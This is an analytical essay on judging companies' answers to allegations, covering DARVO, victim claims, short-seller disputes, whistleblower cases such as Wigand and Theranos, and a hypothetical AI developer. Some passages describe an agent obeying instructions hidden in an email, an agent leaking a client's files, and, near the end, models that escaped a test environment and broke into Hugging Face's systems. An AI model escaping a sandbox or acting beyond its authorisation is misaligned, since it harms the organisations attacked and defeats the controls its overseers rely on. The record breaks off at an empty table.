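|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm to the organisation | Necessary | Figures for its losses, or an account of how the attack disrupted its staff's work |
| No grounds for thinking the organisation partly responsible | Necessary | Security that an outsider would consider adequate |
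| A virtuous organisation | Helpful | A record of good conduct, or charitable status |
| A highly competent criminal | Helpful | Signs that few attackers could have done the same |

Evidence of harm may help companies overcome the lack of sympathy for them. Muncaster quotes Antonetti on the cyberattack on the British Library, where people could empathise with the employees whose work it disrupted. Unlike an organisation, its staff can feel pain. *Corporations are Cyborgs* found that companies get little sympathy as victims, whereas Antonetti and Baghi found that a victim claim works better than the alternatives. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company could gain from the claim and still get far less sympathy than a person would.

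The condition about responsibility depends on what the audience believes, so a company that had ignored a security warning could meet it until people found out. Antonetti (2025), in *Cyberattacks*, accepts that a victim claim could backfire if someone proves internal negligence. The example given is TalkTalk, a British telecoms company that first presented itself as the victim of a crime and was later criticized for its poor security. The advice to stress the attacker's skill has a similar weakness, because a company has a reason to exaggerate that skill and outsiders usually can't check.

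It is also unclear how often a hacked company can meet the condition. James Scobey, head of information security at the software company Keeper Security, told Muncaster that any successful attack requires some failure of controls, and that companies usually have to report a breach before they know who did it. Adam Marrè, who holds the same post at the security firm Arctic Wolf, pointed out that there is no accepted standard of reasonable security, so people blame a company as soon as someone breaks in. Antonetti thinks a victim claim might survive if an employee fell for a fraudulent email, because people can distinguish an organisation from its staff. This is an opinion, not an experimental finding, and it fits poorly with the condition that the audience must not even partly blame the organisation.

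### Failures and leaks at AI developers

Whether an AI developer can use this strategy depends mainly on what went wrong. The table applies the condition about responsibility to five invented events at Corvane.

| Event | Would observers partly blame Corvane? | Did the five experiments test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals get through good security and steal clients' files | Probably not | Yes, for organisations in general |
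| Criminals get in through a flaw that Corvane knew about | Yes | Yes, in general terms: the victim claim was not effective |
| An outsider hides instructions in an email, and Corvane's agent obeys them | Probably | No |
| Corvane's agent sends files to a stranger by mistake | Yes | No |
| An employee gives a newspaper internal documents about the agent's faults | It depends on the documents | No |

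A victim claim looks hopeless when the agent makes the mistake itself. Corvane may well suffer, for instance by losing the client, but it designed the agent and decided when to release it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a negligent developer heavily even when its AI had acted on its own initiative. There is also no human wrongdoer, and Jordan and Kouchaki's results suggest that people don't think better of those who suffer by accident. Corvane could try to present its own agent as the offender. A few readers might accept that, since some of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors assigned fault to an AI, but these studies did not test it.

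Hidden instructions are a harder case. Attackers can plant text in a web page or an email that an AI system reads and follows as if it came from the user. Corvane could then blame a real criminal. But a client could reasonably answer that an office agent has to read strangers' emails, and that Corvane should have prepared it for hostile ones. Until someone tests how people divide the blame in such cases, it is safer to assume that the condition fails.

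If criminals steal confidential data from a developer's servers, the situation is much closer to the one Antonetti and Baghi studied, but two differences could matter. People may expect better security from a company that builds advanced AI than from a shop or a library, and so be quicker to see negligence. Also, the experiments were about an apology, and a developer that lost only its own secrets, such as its unreleased models, has no injured customers to apologise to.

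A leak by an employee differs more fundamentally from the cases in Antonetti and Baghi's research, where organisations blamed a criminal whom nobody was inclined to defend. A developer that says a whistleblower betrayed it is claiming to be the victim of its accuser, which is the last part of DARVO. OpenAI came close to this in October 2026 when it called three safety researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". The nearest experimental evidence is David's claim to be a victim of false allegations, but David and his accuser were both individuals. Observers may find it much easier to sympathise with an engineer who has lost a job than with a company.

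Such a claim can also be true without answering the allegation. Corvane's engineer could have broken a confidentiality agreement and still been right that the agent leaked a client's files, whereas David could not be a victim of false allegations if Emma was telling the truth. To meet the first of Antonetti and Baghi's conditions, Corvane would have to show that the disclosure itself did harm, for example by exposing a client's data or a security weakness. Embarrassment over the documents' contents would not count for much, because Corvane's own conduct caused that harm.

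## What a response shows about whether the allegation is true

Suppose Corvane's agent never leaked any files and the engineer misread a log. Corvane would deny the leak, call the engineer careless or malicious, and complain that it was losing customers over a false story. Anyone looking for DARVO would find all three parts in that statement, even though it could be true.

The main objection to treating DARVO as a sign of guilt is that an innocent party who truthfully says it has been wronged will sound much like a guilty one who is bluffing. Also, because Freyd defines DARVO as something that perpetrators do, strictly nobody can identify it until they know who is guilty. A reader who calls Corvane's statement DARVO and then infers that the leak happened has assumed the conclusion.

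Freyd accepts much of this. She writes that DARVO "might raise red flags" but doesn't prove any past action, and that an innocent person might resort to it, though they never have to. She also argues that people can hold someone accountable for using DARVO, whatever happened earlier, because it harms those exposed to it. This seems true of companies too. A smear against the engineer is direct evidence of how Corvane behaves, even if it is weak evidence about the leak.

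### The link with sexual harassment

Freyd's hypothesis is that guilty people use DARVO more than innocent people do. The nearest thing to published support is a 2024 survey by Harsey and colleagues of 602 students at one American university and 335 US adults recruited online. Participants recalled the most serious thing they had been accused of and then rated how closely 18 statements, such as "That never happened" and "I'm the real victim here", matched their reply. Later they reported how often they had engaged in 19 kinds of sexual harassment.

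| Correlation with self-reported harassment | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| DARVO as a whole | .13 | .65 |
| Denial | .04 (not significant) | .45 |
| Attack | .12 | .64 |
| Reversing victim and offender | .13 | .59 |

Based on the squared correlations, DARVO as a whole accounts for under 2% of the variation among students and 42% among the online adults. The Center for Institutional Courage, which funded the work, announced a "striking link", but that overstates the student result.

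The online result is much stronger, but there is some reason to doubt it. Harsey and colleagues excluded 247 of the 582 online participants for poor-quality answers. Of those who remained, 19% said they had threatened someone with retaliation for not cooperating sexually, compared with three of the 602 students. The online adults may have behaved worse or been more candid, but some may still have been answering carelessly, and people who choose high numbers on every question will create a correlation between any two scales.

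To learn anything from Corvane's reply about whether the allegation is true, a third party needs to know how often companies respond this way when an allegation is true and how often they do so when it is false. A correlation among individuals gives neither figure. Even if reliable, it would show only that people who harass others more also tend to respond more aggressively when confronted, usually about something other than harassment. Only ten students and six online adults described an accusation of sexual misconduct. DARVO was also common, with 32% of the students and 48% of the online adults reporting that they used all three elements.

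Harsey and colleagues had collected data much better suited to testing whether DARVO is associated with culpability. For a separate study, they randomly asked participants to recall being accused of something they had done or something they believed they had not done. The 2024 paper does not report how often each group used DARVO. The Center for Institutional Courage's *April 2023 Courage in Action* (2023) announced a conference presentation on whether DARVO is associated with culpability. Freyd's page, which includes items from April 2026, still lists that work as a poster and not as a journal article.

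### How far a reply should change your mind

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the reply = odds before the reply × (how often true allegations lead to this reply ÷ how often false allegations do)

The table below uses invented numbers for 100 true allegations against companies and 100 false ones, so the odds start out even. An allegation can count in more than one row, because a company can both attack its accuser and open its records.

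| What the company does | True allegations | False allegations | Chance that the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it and attacks the accuser | 80 | 60 | 80 ÷ 140 = 57% |
| Opens its records to outsiders | 10 | 50 | 10 ÷ 60 = 17% |
| Keeps its records closed | 90 | 50 | 90 ÷ 140 = 64% |

An attack on the accuser raises belief that the allegation is true only from 50% to 57%. Four out of five guilty companies attack their accusers here, but so do most innocent ones. Opening the records lowers that belief by much more, because innocent companies are five times as likely to do it. Keeping the records closed is slightly stronger evidence of guilt than an attack, though it attracts much less attention.

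If only 10% of false allegations led to an attack, an attack would raise belief in the allegation to 89%. How strongly an attack suggests that an allegation is true therefore depends heavily on how often innocent companies attack.

The starting point matters as well. Someone who gave the engineer's story only a 20% chance should move to 25% after Corvane's attack.

### Companies that fought their accusers

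Disputes with short sellers provide some evidence on real companies. These investors profit when a share price falls, and some bet against a company and then publish a report accusing it of fraud or other failings. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, followed 351 such reports on US-listed companies between 1996 and 2018. They recorded each company's response within about two weeks and what later happened to the company. The outcomes included removal from a stock exchange (delisting) and accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

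| Response | Share of reports | Later delisted | Later faced SEC enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Denial | 28% | 26% | 3% |
| Extra information | 12% | 30% | 2% |
| Lawsuit, or threat of one | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | 50% | 29% |
| All reports | 100% | 25% | 6% |

If we treat delisting as a rough sign that the accuser was right, denial was almost useless as evidence, because companies that denied the report were delisted at about the same rate as everyone else. A lawsuit or threat raised the odds of delisting from 1:3 to 1:1, so companies that were later delisted were about three times as likely to have made one as companies that stayed listed. That is much stronger evidence than the invented attack above, but it rests on only about 20 companies. None of them later faced SEC enforcement, though at a 6% base rate we'd expect only about one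 to.

The internal investigations are more surprising, because announcing one looks like openness. Brendel and Ryans explain that directors have a duty to investigate when there are clear signs of fraud, so the worst allegations tend to produce investigations. Companies also use outside lawyers, and attorney–client privilege protects the lawyers' findings, so the company can read the report before deciding whether to share it. If Corvane announces that a law firm is looking into the leak, it has committed itself to finding out what happened, but it can still keep the findings private.

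In *Go Down Fighting*, Lamont (2012) studied 266 companies that had threatened, accused or taken action against short sellers. Their shares trailed the market by about 2% a month over the following year, and many of the companies turned out to be frauds. In 1989, officials from three companies told the US Congress that short sellers had victimised them. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the companies with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made false and misleading statements.

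Lamont's findings don't show that the companies that protest most loudly are guilty. Lamont found these disputes through press reports and company announcements, so disputes that stayed private are missing, and attributes the poor returns mainly to obstacles that kept short sellers from correcting inflated prices. Short sellers also have a financial reason to pick targets they can prove something about. An engineer who comes across one alarming log hasn't chosen Corvane in that way, so the engineer's accusation may be less likely to be right.

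In experiments on individuals, *Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) found that people took an angry response to an accusation as a sign of guilt, as did professionals such as fraud investigators and auditors. But people were angrier when the accusation was false. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers caution that "innocent" here meant people who believed they were innocent, and that guilty people may sometimes fake anger.

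These results needn't conflict with the short-seller evidence, because anger in a conversation is mostly spontaneous, while a company's lawyers and press officers decide whether to threaten a lawsuit. If Corvane's chief executive loses their temper in an interview, that is weak evidence against the company. A planned campaign against the engineer deserves more suspicion, though how much more is uncertain.

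### Costly signals

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals something others can't see directly. It works when the action is worthwhile for one kind of company but not for the other. Openness separates honest companies from dishonest ones if two conditions hold:

- For a company with nothing to hide, opening up costs less than being believed is worth.
- For a company with something to hide, opening up costs more than being believed is worth.

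Suppose being believed is worth $5 million to Corvane, and letting outside reviewers examine its logs costs $1 million in staff time. If there was no leak, Corvane should let them in. If there was a leak, the reviewers have an 80% chance of finding it, and discovery would cost Corvane another $10 million, including lost trust. Letting them in would then have an expected cost of $9 million, which is more than the $5 million Corvane could gain, so it should keep them out. A third party who sees Corvane let the reviewers in therefore has good reason to believe it, even before the reviewers report.

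Common responses differ a great deal by this standard.

| Response | Cost if there is nothing to hide | Extra cost if there is something to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Bare apology ("We are sorry for any concern") | Almost none | Almost none |
| Detailed timeline | Staff time, and the risk of honest mistakes | Each false detail is something that a witness or a log can contradict |
| Outside access to records | Staff time, and some exposure of secrets | Reviewers may find the failure |
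| Waiver of confidentiality | The engineer may reveal unrelated secrets or repeat a false story | The engineer and other witnesses can give the evidence |

A bare apology may improve a company's image, but it is almost no evidence of what happened, because a company can apologize whether or not the allegation is true. A specific admission, such as "Our agent sent 14 files to a stranger", is strong evidence of a leak, since an innocent company would have little reason to make it. Such admissions are rare. Brendel and Ryans found no company in their sample that simply accepted the short seller's allegations, although they mention one outside it, the wifi provider Gowex, whose chief executive confessed.

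A timeline is credible only to the extent that somebody can check it. If Corvane publishes false times and file counts while the engineer is free to respond, it risks being caught, but a confidentiality agreement that stops the engineer from responding removes most of that risk. Waiving the agreement therefore makes Corvane's other signals more reliable. The waiver could also cover the findings of Corvane's own investigation. A promise to publish those findings is stronger evidence if Corvane makes it before reading them, because a guilty company that has already read them can decline to make the promise.

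Brendel and Ryans think that suing an accuser may be a credible sign of innocence, because a lawsuit is expensive and can force the company to hand over sensitive records. But they point out that a guilty company can sue as a bluff if its accuser can't afford a defence. If Corvane sued a large newspaper and pursued the case all the way to trial, that would count in its favour much more than a threatening letter to an unemployed engineer.

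### Innocent companies that stay closed

Many innocent companies will send none of these signals. In Fortune (2025), partners at the law firm Paul Hastings warn companies facing short-seller reports that reflexive denials can backfire, and that legal and investor relations teams must vet any response. Brendel and Ryans add that a company may be liable for errors in its statement, and that replying can make a weak accuser look important. On average, share prices fell 14% when the report came out at companies that went on to respond, and did not fall at companies that stayed silent, so silence may often mean that the allegation wasn't worth answering.

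DeCelles and colleagues found that people judged silent suspects to be at least as guilty as those who angrily denied the accusation. But among companies targeted by short sellers, those that stayed silent were delisted about as often as the rest, which gives little support to treating silence as a sign of guilt.

Gaps in an account do not prove guilt either. In *Misguided Pragmatism*, Kaesmann, Colwell and colleagues (2023) placed innocent witnesses under varying degrees of suspicion. Most deliberately left out information, especially if they thought someone could use it against them. A nervous legal department may likewise leave information out of Corvane's timeline.

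Privacy law might prevent Corvane from publishing the engineer's personnel file, and the logs could contain the client's confidential data or show attackers how to trigger the fault. In the invented example, half of the innocent companies opened their records. If such obstacles reduced that share to 15%, closed records would raise belief in the allegation from 50% to just 51%. These obstacles apply less to showing the records in confidence to a reviewer whom the client trusts, so a company that cites privacy and also refuses a confidential review has explained only part of its secrecy.

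### Openness with a chosen scope

A guilty company can also appear open by controlling what outsiders see. Corvane could fix the fault before inviting reviewers to test its agent, or give them logs that start the day after the leak. If that cut their chance of finding the leak from 80% to 20%, the expected cost of giving them access would fall from $9 million to $3 million. Being believed is worth $5 million, so a guilty Corvane would let reviewers in too, and doing so would no longer distinguish it from an innocent company.

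With these numbers, access separates the two only if the reviewers have more than a 40% chance of finding a real leak. Outsiders can't calculate that chance, but they can ask who chose the reviewers, the records and the dates, whether the reviewers could question the engineer, and who controls publication. A review can still be useful if the developer has some control over what is published. Anthropic, for example, can require narrow redactions from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but cannot veto its reports. Outsiders can also ask what the reviewers were told to investigate. If Corvane asks them only whether files left its systems, they could answer correctly without learning that managers had ignored a warning.

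## How companies in other industries treated whistleblowers and were judged

Outsiders seldom see a company's records early in a dispute, but in older industries some of those records became public years later. We can therefore compare what people first thought of a whistleblower with what documents and courts later established.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected cases to help policymakers design an office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and over 40% concern governments, not companies. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each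 case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

Most results are ranges because the sources didn't always make clear what had happened. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) definitely suffered retaliation, and counting all the unclear cases would raise the share to 67%.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
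| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

Before reporting, at least 43% of these people feared retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% worried about their social standing. Because all of them did report, these figures can't be used to estimate how many others kept quiet out of fear. Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and said nothing, but found too little to publish.

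The sample also has an acknowledged bias towards famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become well known. This bias could inflate the retaliation figure, since an employer has to know whom to punish, and a dismissal or death threat helps to make a case famous. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random draw from all whistleblowers, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 73%. It is safer to conclude that retaliation is common in prominent cases than to expect it in 57–67% of disputes at AI developers.

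Beri and Baker's findings on motives are more useful for judging a dispute. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons for reporting, and at least 33% seemed to have a grudge. All of them had tipped successfully, so a "disgruntled former employee" can still have something real to report. But we can't tell from these lists whether a grudge makes a report less likely to be true, because that would require a comparable set of reports that turned out to be false.

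Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. So when an engineer goes to a newspaper, it is worth asking whether managers heard the complaint first and how they responded.

### Using a whistleblower's distress

A whistleblower who has lost a job, friends and sleep may well seem unstable, and an employer can use that to cast doubt on the report. Whistleblowers in the United States and Europe have described this tactic in research interviews. One was a senior executive in charge of risk at a large British bank, which made him redundant after he repeatedly warned about dangerous lending. A supposedly independent review by the bank's own audit firm then concluded that he was unreasonable and overly emotional. Another released a Swiss bank's data about tax evasion through WikiLeaks. Prosecutors wanted him to undergo three psychiatric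 evaluations, and he refused. A court later reprimanded the bank for intimidating him and his family.

The distress was often real, which made the tactic hard to answer. To win compensation for retaliation, these whistleblowers had to describe how badly it had hurt them, which also gave their employers evidence that they were unwell. Several learned to hide their anger, and many would talk about their mental health only off the record. Observers may expect a mistreated whistleblower to look distressed and an honest one to look calm, but few people can do both at once.

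Only 22 whistleblowers took part in these interviews, many of them recruited through campaign groups and personal contacts, and they gave their own accounts of what happened. The interviews show how an employer can use a whistleblower's distress as an argument against them, but not how often this happens.

Kathy Ahern, who has written about the same tactic in a nursing journal, offers some warning signs in Retraction Watch's *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers*. One of the more useful is that complaints about an employee begin only after the employee has reported something. Ahern also suggests that a set of symptoms, including distrust and a desperate need to be believed, is "definitive" of mistreatment if the employer has found no misconduct and called the employee unstable. This goes too far, because an employee who was honestly mistaken, and whose employer investigated properly,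 could have the same symptoms and receive the same findings. Ahern does add that researchers still need to test the idea.

### Brown & Williamson and Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest cigarette company in the United States, in 1989. The company fired him in March 1993. Wigand later alleged that its executives knew nicotine was addictive, and that its former chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, lied to Congress by saying he believed it was not. He also said that a company lawyer cut discussion of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a scientific meeting. According to Wigand, the company also kept the flavouring coumarin in its pipe tobacco after he warned that it could cause cancer.

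Brown & Williamson acted against Wigand well before the public had heard of him. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast his story in February 1996, and Lautenberg (1996) put the transcript into the US Senate record in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*. According to the programme, the company fired Wigand and a few months later sued him for discussing his severance package. It also stopped his severance pay and his family's health benefits, although one of his daughters needed expensive daily care. It restored the benefits once he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

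In January 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* published testimony Wigand had given in a Mississippi lawsuit against the tobacco industry. Brown & Williamson's lawyers responded "mostly by attacking Wigand's credibility", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. One of them, Gordon Smith, called Wigand's life "a pattern of lies" and said Wigand had faced accusations of shoplifting, spousal abuse and failing to pay child support. Wigand's lawyer said the accusers had withdrawn all three. Smith did answer the charge about coumarin, saying the company had used it safely and no longer used it.

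The company spent weeks preparing its attack on Wigand. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) describes how it hired an investigation firm, which compiled a 500-page dossier titled *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*. Its headings included unlawful activity, lies under oath and mental illness. Some entries were potentially serious, such as contradictions in Wigand's testimony about fire-safe cigarettes. Wigand said that he had since analysed more documents and was no longer under the same agreement with the company. Other entries recorded that he had returned a damaged knife to a shop and asked for a refund on two purchases.

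John Scanlon, a public relations consultant, had the job of spreading these allegations. He told Brenner that Wigand was without doubt a liar, but admitted he had never met Wigand or asked him about the allegations.

Journalists, the first outsiders to judge the allegations, handled them very differently. Don Hewitt, who ran *60 Minutes* and was a friend of Scanlon's, told Brenner that Scanlon had strongly influenced him at first. A television reporter in Louisville, where Wigand lived, broadcast a report about Wigand's marriage after receiving an anonymous tip. A newspaper reporter there received a similar letter, suspected that the tobacco industry had sent it, and decided to investigate.

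Brown & Williamson's side then sent the whole dossier to the *Wall Street Journal*, which checked its main claims and concluded that many of the serious ones rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence." Some were demonstrably untrue, including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Smith insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies. *60 Minutes* pointed out that the dossier left out Wigand's good performance reviews from his first three years, which were followed by worse ones only in his fourth. The reviews alone don't show whether he performed worse that year or the company marked him down for arguing about coumarin.

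Hewitt changed his mind too. After Scanlon had pressed the allegations for weeks, Hewitt came to think that the programme should cover the campaign itself as part of the evidence about how the company behaved.

None of these judges was entirely detached. An investigator working for Wigand's side had spent seven hours taking the *Journal*'s reporter through the dossier. CBS had paid Wigand $12,000 to analyse another tobacco company's documents and had agreed to cover his costs if Brown & Williamson won its lawsuit against him. Scanlon had been a consultant to *Vanity Fair*, which published Brenner's article. Readers therefore have reason to look for evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of Wigand.

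In October 1995, three months before the newspaper received the dossier, *'Impact Booster'* (Freedman, 1995) had already described two internal Brown & Williamson reports on how ammonia compounds in cigarettes increased the delivery of nicotine, which matched one of Wigand's claims. A paralegal had also taken thousands of pages of other confidential documents from a law firm. These had reached scientists at the University of California, who wrote in a medical journal that Brown & Williamson had known for 30 years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer.

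The claim about the minutes took longer to check. *Day 92* (2012), an account of a Montreal trial by an observer who plainly sympathised with Wigand, describes three versions of the minutes of a 1989 meeting in Vancouver. They are 15, 12 and 3 pages long, and only the longest contains the word "addiction". Wigand had remembered about 18 pages, but somebody had clearly removed most of the text. He testified that the lawyer Kendrick Wells made the cuts, which Wells had denied under oath in 1996. The documents don't show who made them.

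Smith had predicted that cross-examination would expose Wigand as "a master of deceit". That July, lawyers questioned him for the company's lawsuit in its own office tower. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Wigand had kept a diary of conversations at work, which he said he had written within weeks of the conversations. A diary from the time is better evidence than a memory from years later, though it was still his own account. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* describes his testimony in the states' lawsuits as the most important evidence to come from inside the industry. The industry's suits against him ended with a wider agreement in June 1997.

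In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found Brown & Williamson and several other cigarette companies liable for civil fraud and racketeering. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she found the companies had lied to the public, suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. But she also found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. Jeffrey Wigand, the Brown & Williamson whistleblower, had accused its former chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, of almost exactly that, so the ruling supports the core of Wigand's story but leaves one of its most memorable parts unproven.

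### Theranos and Tyler Shultz

Theranos was a Californian start-up that said it had transformed blood testing. In April 2014, after eight months at the company, Tyler Shultz emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. One of his concerns was that Theranos threw out inconvenient results when it measured how reliable its tests were.

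Holmes passed the email to the company's president, Sunny Balwani. KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Balwani belittled Shultz's knowledge of basic mathematics and laboratory science. He also disparaged Shultz's relationship with his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. In the experiment on scientific claims described earlier, attacks on a scientist's ability barely affected readers. But Balwani's reply was an internal email, and a junior employee could still infer from it that nobody was going to investigate.

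Shultz complained to New York State under a false name and later became a source for the *Journal*. KQED reported that Theranos accused him of leaking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement. Shultz said the company also sent lawyers to press him to name other whistleblowers and hired private investigators to follow him. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, a cost that would have forced most junior employees to give up the dispute.

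The Theranos board could have judged the complaint early. George Shultz, grandfather of the whistleblower Tyler Shultz, had recruited board members including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former defence secretary William Perry. Tyler told Michigan Public (2022) that he had urged his grandfather to lead the board in holding Holmes to account but could not persuade him. According to CBS News' *Theranos Whistleblower Reportedly Grandson Of George Shultz*, the two ended up communicating mostly through lawyers.

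George Shultz knew the whistleblower, his grandson, far better than most third parties ever do, but still didn't believe him. Shultz had put his own reputation and his friends' behind Holmes, so believing his grandson meant accepting that he had misled his friends. His reputation may also have reassured outsiders, who could easily assume that such a board had checked the technology, though neither they nor the board had evidence that it worked.

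Juries later convicted both Holmes and Balwani of fraud. In February 2025, an appeals court opinion by Judge Nguyen (2025), *USA v. Holmes*, upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million. The same judge's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) reached the same result that December. The cases concerned lies to investors about what the technology could do, so the courts did not rule on each of Shultz's complaints or on how Theranos had treated him. But the convictions make it very hard to think that he had simply misunderstood the mathematics.

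The accusation that Shultz had given company information to outsiders had some basis, since he had spoken to a regulator and a newspaper. Even if this broke his agreement, it had no bearing on whether the blood tests worked.

### Renault's three executives

In January 2011, the French carmaker Renault accused three of its executives of selling secrets about its electric cars. It suspended them and then dismissed them. The affair had started with an anonymous letter. Renault filed a criminal complaint and presented itself as the victim of industrial espionage. Its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said on television that the company was certain of its case. The three men denied everything.

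Renault's claim was easy to believe at first. Electric cars were among its most valuable projects, and few people would expect a large company to accuse its own senior managers in public without good evidence. France's industry minister spoke of economic warfare. The public had heard Renault's accusation and the men's denials, but had not seen the evidence Renault said it was relying on.

Outsiders could check one detail of the accusation, that the men had hidden money in foreign bank accounts. In March the Paris prosecutor announced that investigators had found no such accounts. Renault apologised to the three men the same day and promised to compensate them. Suspicion turned to a member of Renault's security staff, and to the possibility that somebody had sold the company a false story. Renault's chief operating officer, Patrick Pélata, left that post in April.

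Renault may well have been the victim of a swindle, but not by the people it dismissed. A company can sincerely believe it was wronged and still blame the wrong person. Renault's apology was weak evidence of honesty because the prosecutor had already discredited its case. Letting someone independent examine the supposed bank accounts before dismissing anyone would have been stronger evidence.

The case is a limited guide to whistleblowing because the three executives had not reported a failure. It is more relevant to situations where an AI developer accuses its staff of a leak and says confidentiality prevents it from showing the proof.

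### Tesla and Martin Tripp

Martin Tripp was a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. In 2018 he gave a journalist internal information about waste at the factory and alleged that Tesla had put damaged battery cells into cars. Tesla denied that unsafe batteries had reached customers.

In June 2018 Tesla sued Tripp, accusing him of hacking its systems and passing confidential data to outsiders. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had already told staff that an employee had committed sabotage. Tripp denied hacking and said he was a whistleblower. Tesla also passed on a report that he was threatening violence at the factory, but the local sheriff's office found no credible threat.

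In September 2020 a federal judge ruled for Tesla on several points in its dispute with Tripp and rejected his claim that the company had defamed him. Tripp later agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 to end the case. Someone who had followed the Wigand case might have concluded that Tesla was trying to crush an honest employee, but the judge saw important parts of the dispute differently.

The court dealt mainly with what Tripp had taken and what Tesla had said about him, and did not have to decide whether all his warnings about batteries were right. Tesla's legal success is therefore good evidence that Tripp broke rules, but much weaker evidence about the safety of its cars. The sheriff's finding doesn't prove that Tesla invented the threat, because a company that receives such a report has reason to pass it on before it knows whether it is true.

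Tripp's case is a useful corrective to the other three because a company with a substantial legal complaint responded with harsh words and a lawsuit, as companies hiding fraud had done.

### What investors did

Investors can punish a company faster than a court can, but they respond both to whether they believe an allegation and to how much they expect it to cost. The tobacco case shows how hard these two responses are to separate. In March 1996 the Liggett Group, the smallest of the large US cigarette companies, broke with the others and agreed to settle the states' claims. Shares in Philip Morris, a much larger competitor, then fell 16% in five days, according to Brenner.

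Much of the evidence about nicotine had been public for months by then. The new development was that one company had agreed to pay, which made it more likely that the others would have to. Three former Philip Morris employees also came forward that month, so the fall can't be attributed to the settlement alone. Investors may have believed Wigand before March but expected the industry to keep winning in court, so the calm share price then doesn't show that they thought he was lying.

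Theranos had no public share price. Its investors bought shares privately, relying on what Holmes and Balwani told them, and had no daily market price to show them other people's doubts. Short sellers also could not easily profit from finding the fraud. A privately owned AI developer would escape the same kind of scrutiny, leaving more of it to the board and staff.

### How long it took to find out

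These four cases show how long people had to rely on first impressions. Because they were chosen for their known outcomes, they can't be used to estimate how often whistleblowers turn out to be right.

| Case | Company's response | Finding that tested it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigand | Dossier reaches the *Journal*, January 1996 | Kessler's ruling, August 2006 | Over ten years |
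| Shultz | Balwani's reply, spring 2014 | Holmes's conviction, January 2022 | Nearly eight years |
| Renault | Executives suspended, January 2011 | Prosecutor's announcement, March 2011 | About ten weeks |
| Tripp | Lawsuit, June 2018 | Judge's ruling, September 2020 | Just over two years |

Early on, people mostly judged by reputation. George Shultz trusted Holmes, Hewitt listened to a friend, and much of France assumed that Renault had proof. Later judgments rested on bank records, internal reports and testimony under oath. Some cases were resolved faster than others partly because the claims were more specific. A prosecutor can find out within weeks whether a bank account exists. Establishing what tobacco executives knew about nicotine over several decades required thousands of documents that their lawyers had kept confidential.

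Companies also made the public wait longer to hear whistleblowers' allegations. CBS interviewed Wigand in August 1995, but its managers held the interview back because they feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for interfering with his confidentiality agreement. *60 Minutes* broadcast it to millions of viewers about six months later, only after the *Journal* had published his testimony. Lautenberg warned fellow senators that if tobacco companies could intimidate two national networks (Philip Morris had sued ABC for $10 billion), smaller news organisations would find it even harder to report on them.

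Some checks take days rather than years. The *Journal* appears to have received the dossier on Wigand around 27 January 1996, and it published its findings on 1 February. Its reporters could look up in that time whether Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting, but without Brown & Williamson's own files they could not have established so quickly what the company knew about nicotine.

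## How AI developers' accounts of their own incidents were received

Companies had to explain AI failures to the public well before ChatGPT appeared. In *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, Prahl and Goh (2021) studied 23 such failures, the companies' statements and the media coverage. They found that several responses from the standard crisis guides could work, while others tended to fail. They also identified a newer strategy, in which a company exploits uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system.

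Some of the replies may have been well received only because the failure was small. A company can easily be gracious about a harmless software error, and journalists will probably be lenient whatever it says.

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had to explain why their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. They could still cite uncertainty about who was accountable as a defence. A developer in that position can blame the firm that set up the test, the model or itself.

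### OpenAI's first account

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public two days after its first alert, but Hugging Face had already reported the attack without knowing who was behind it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
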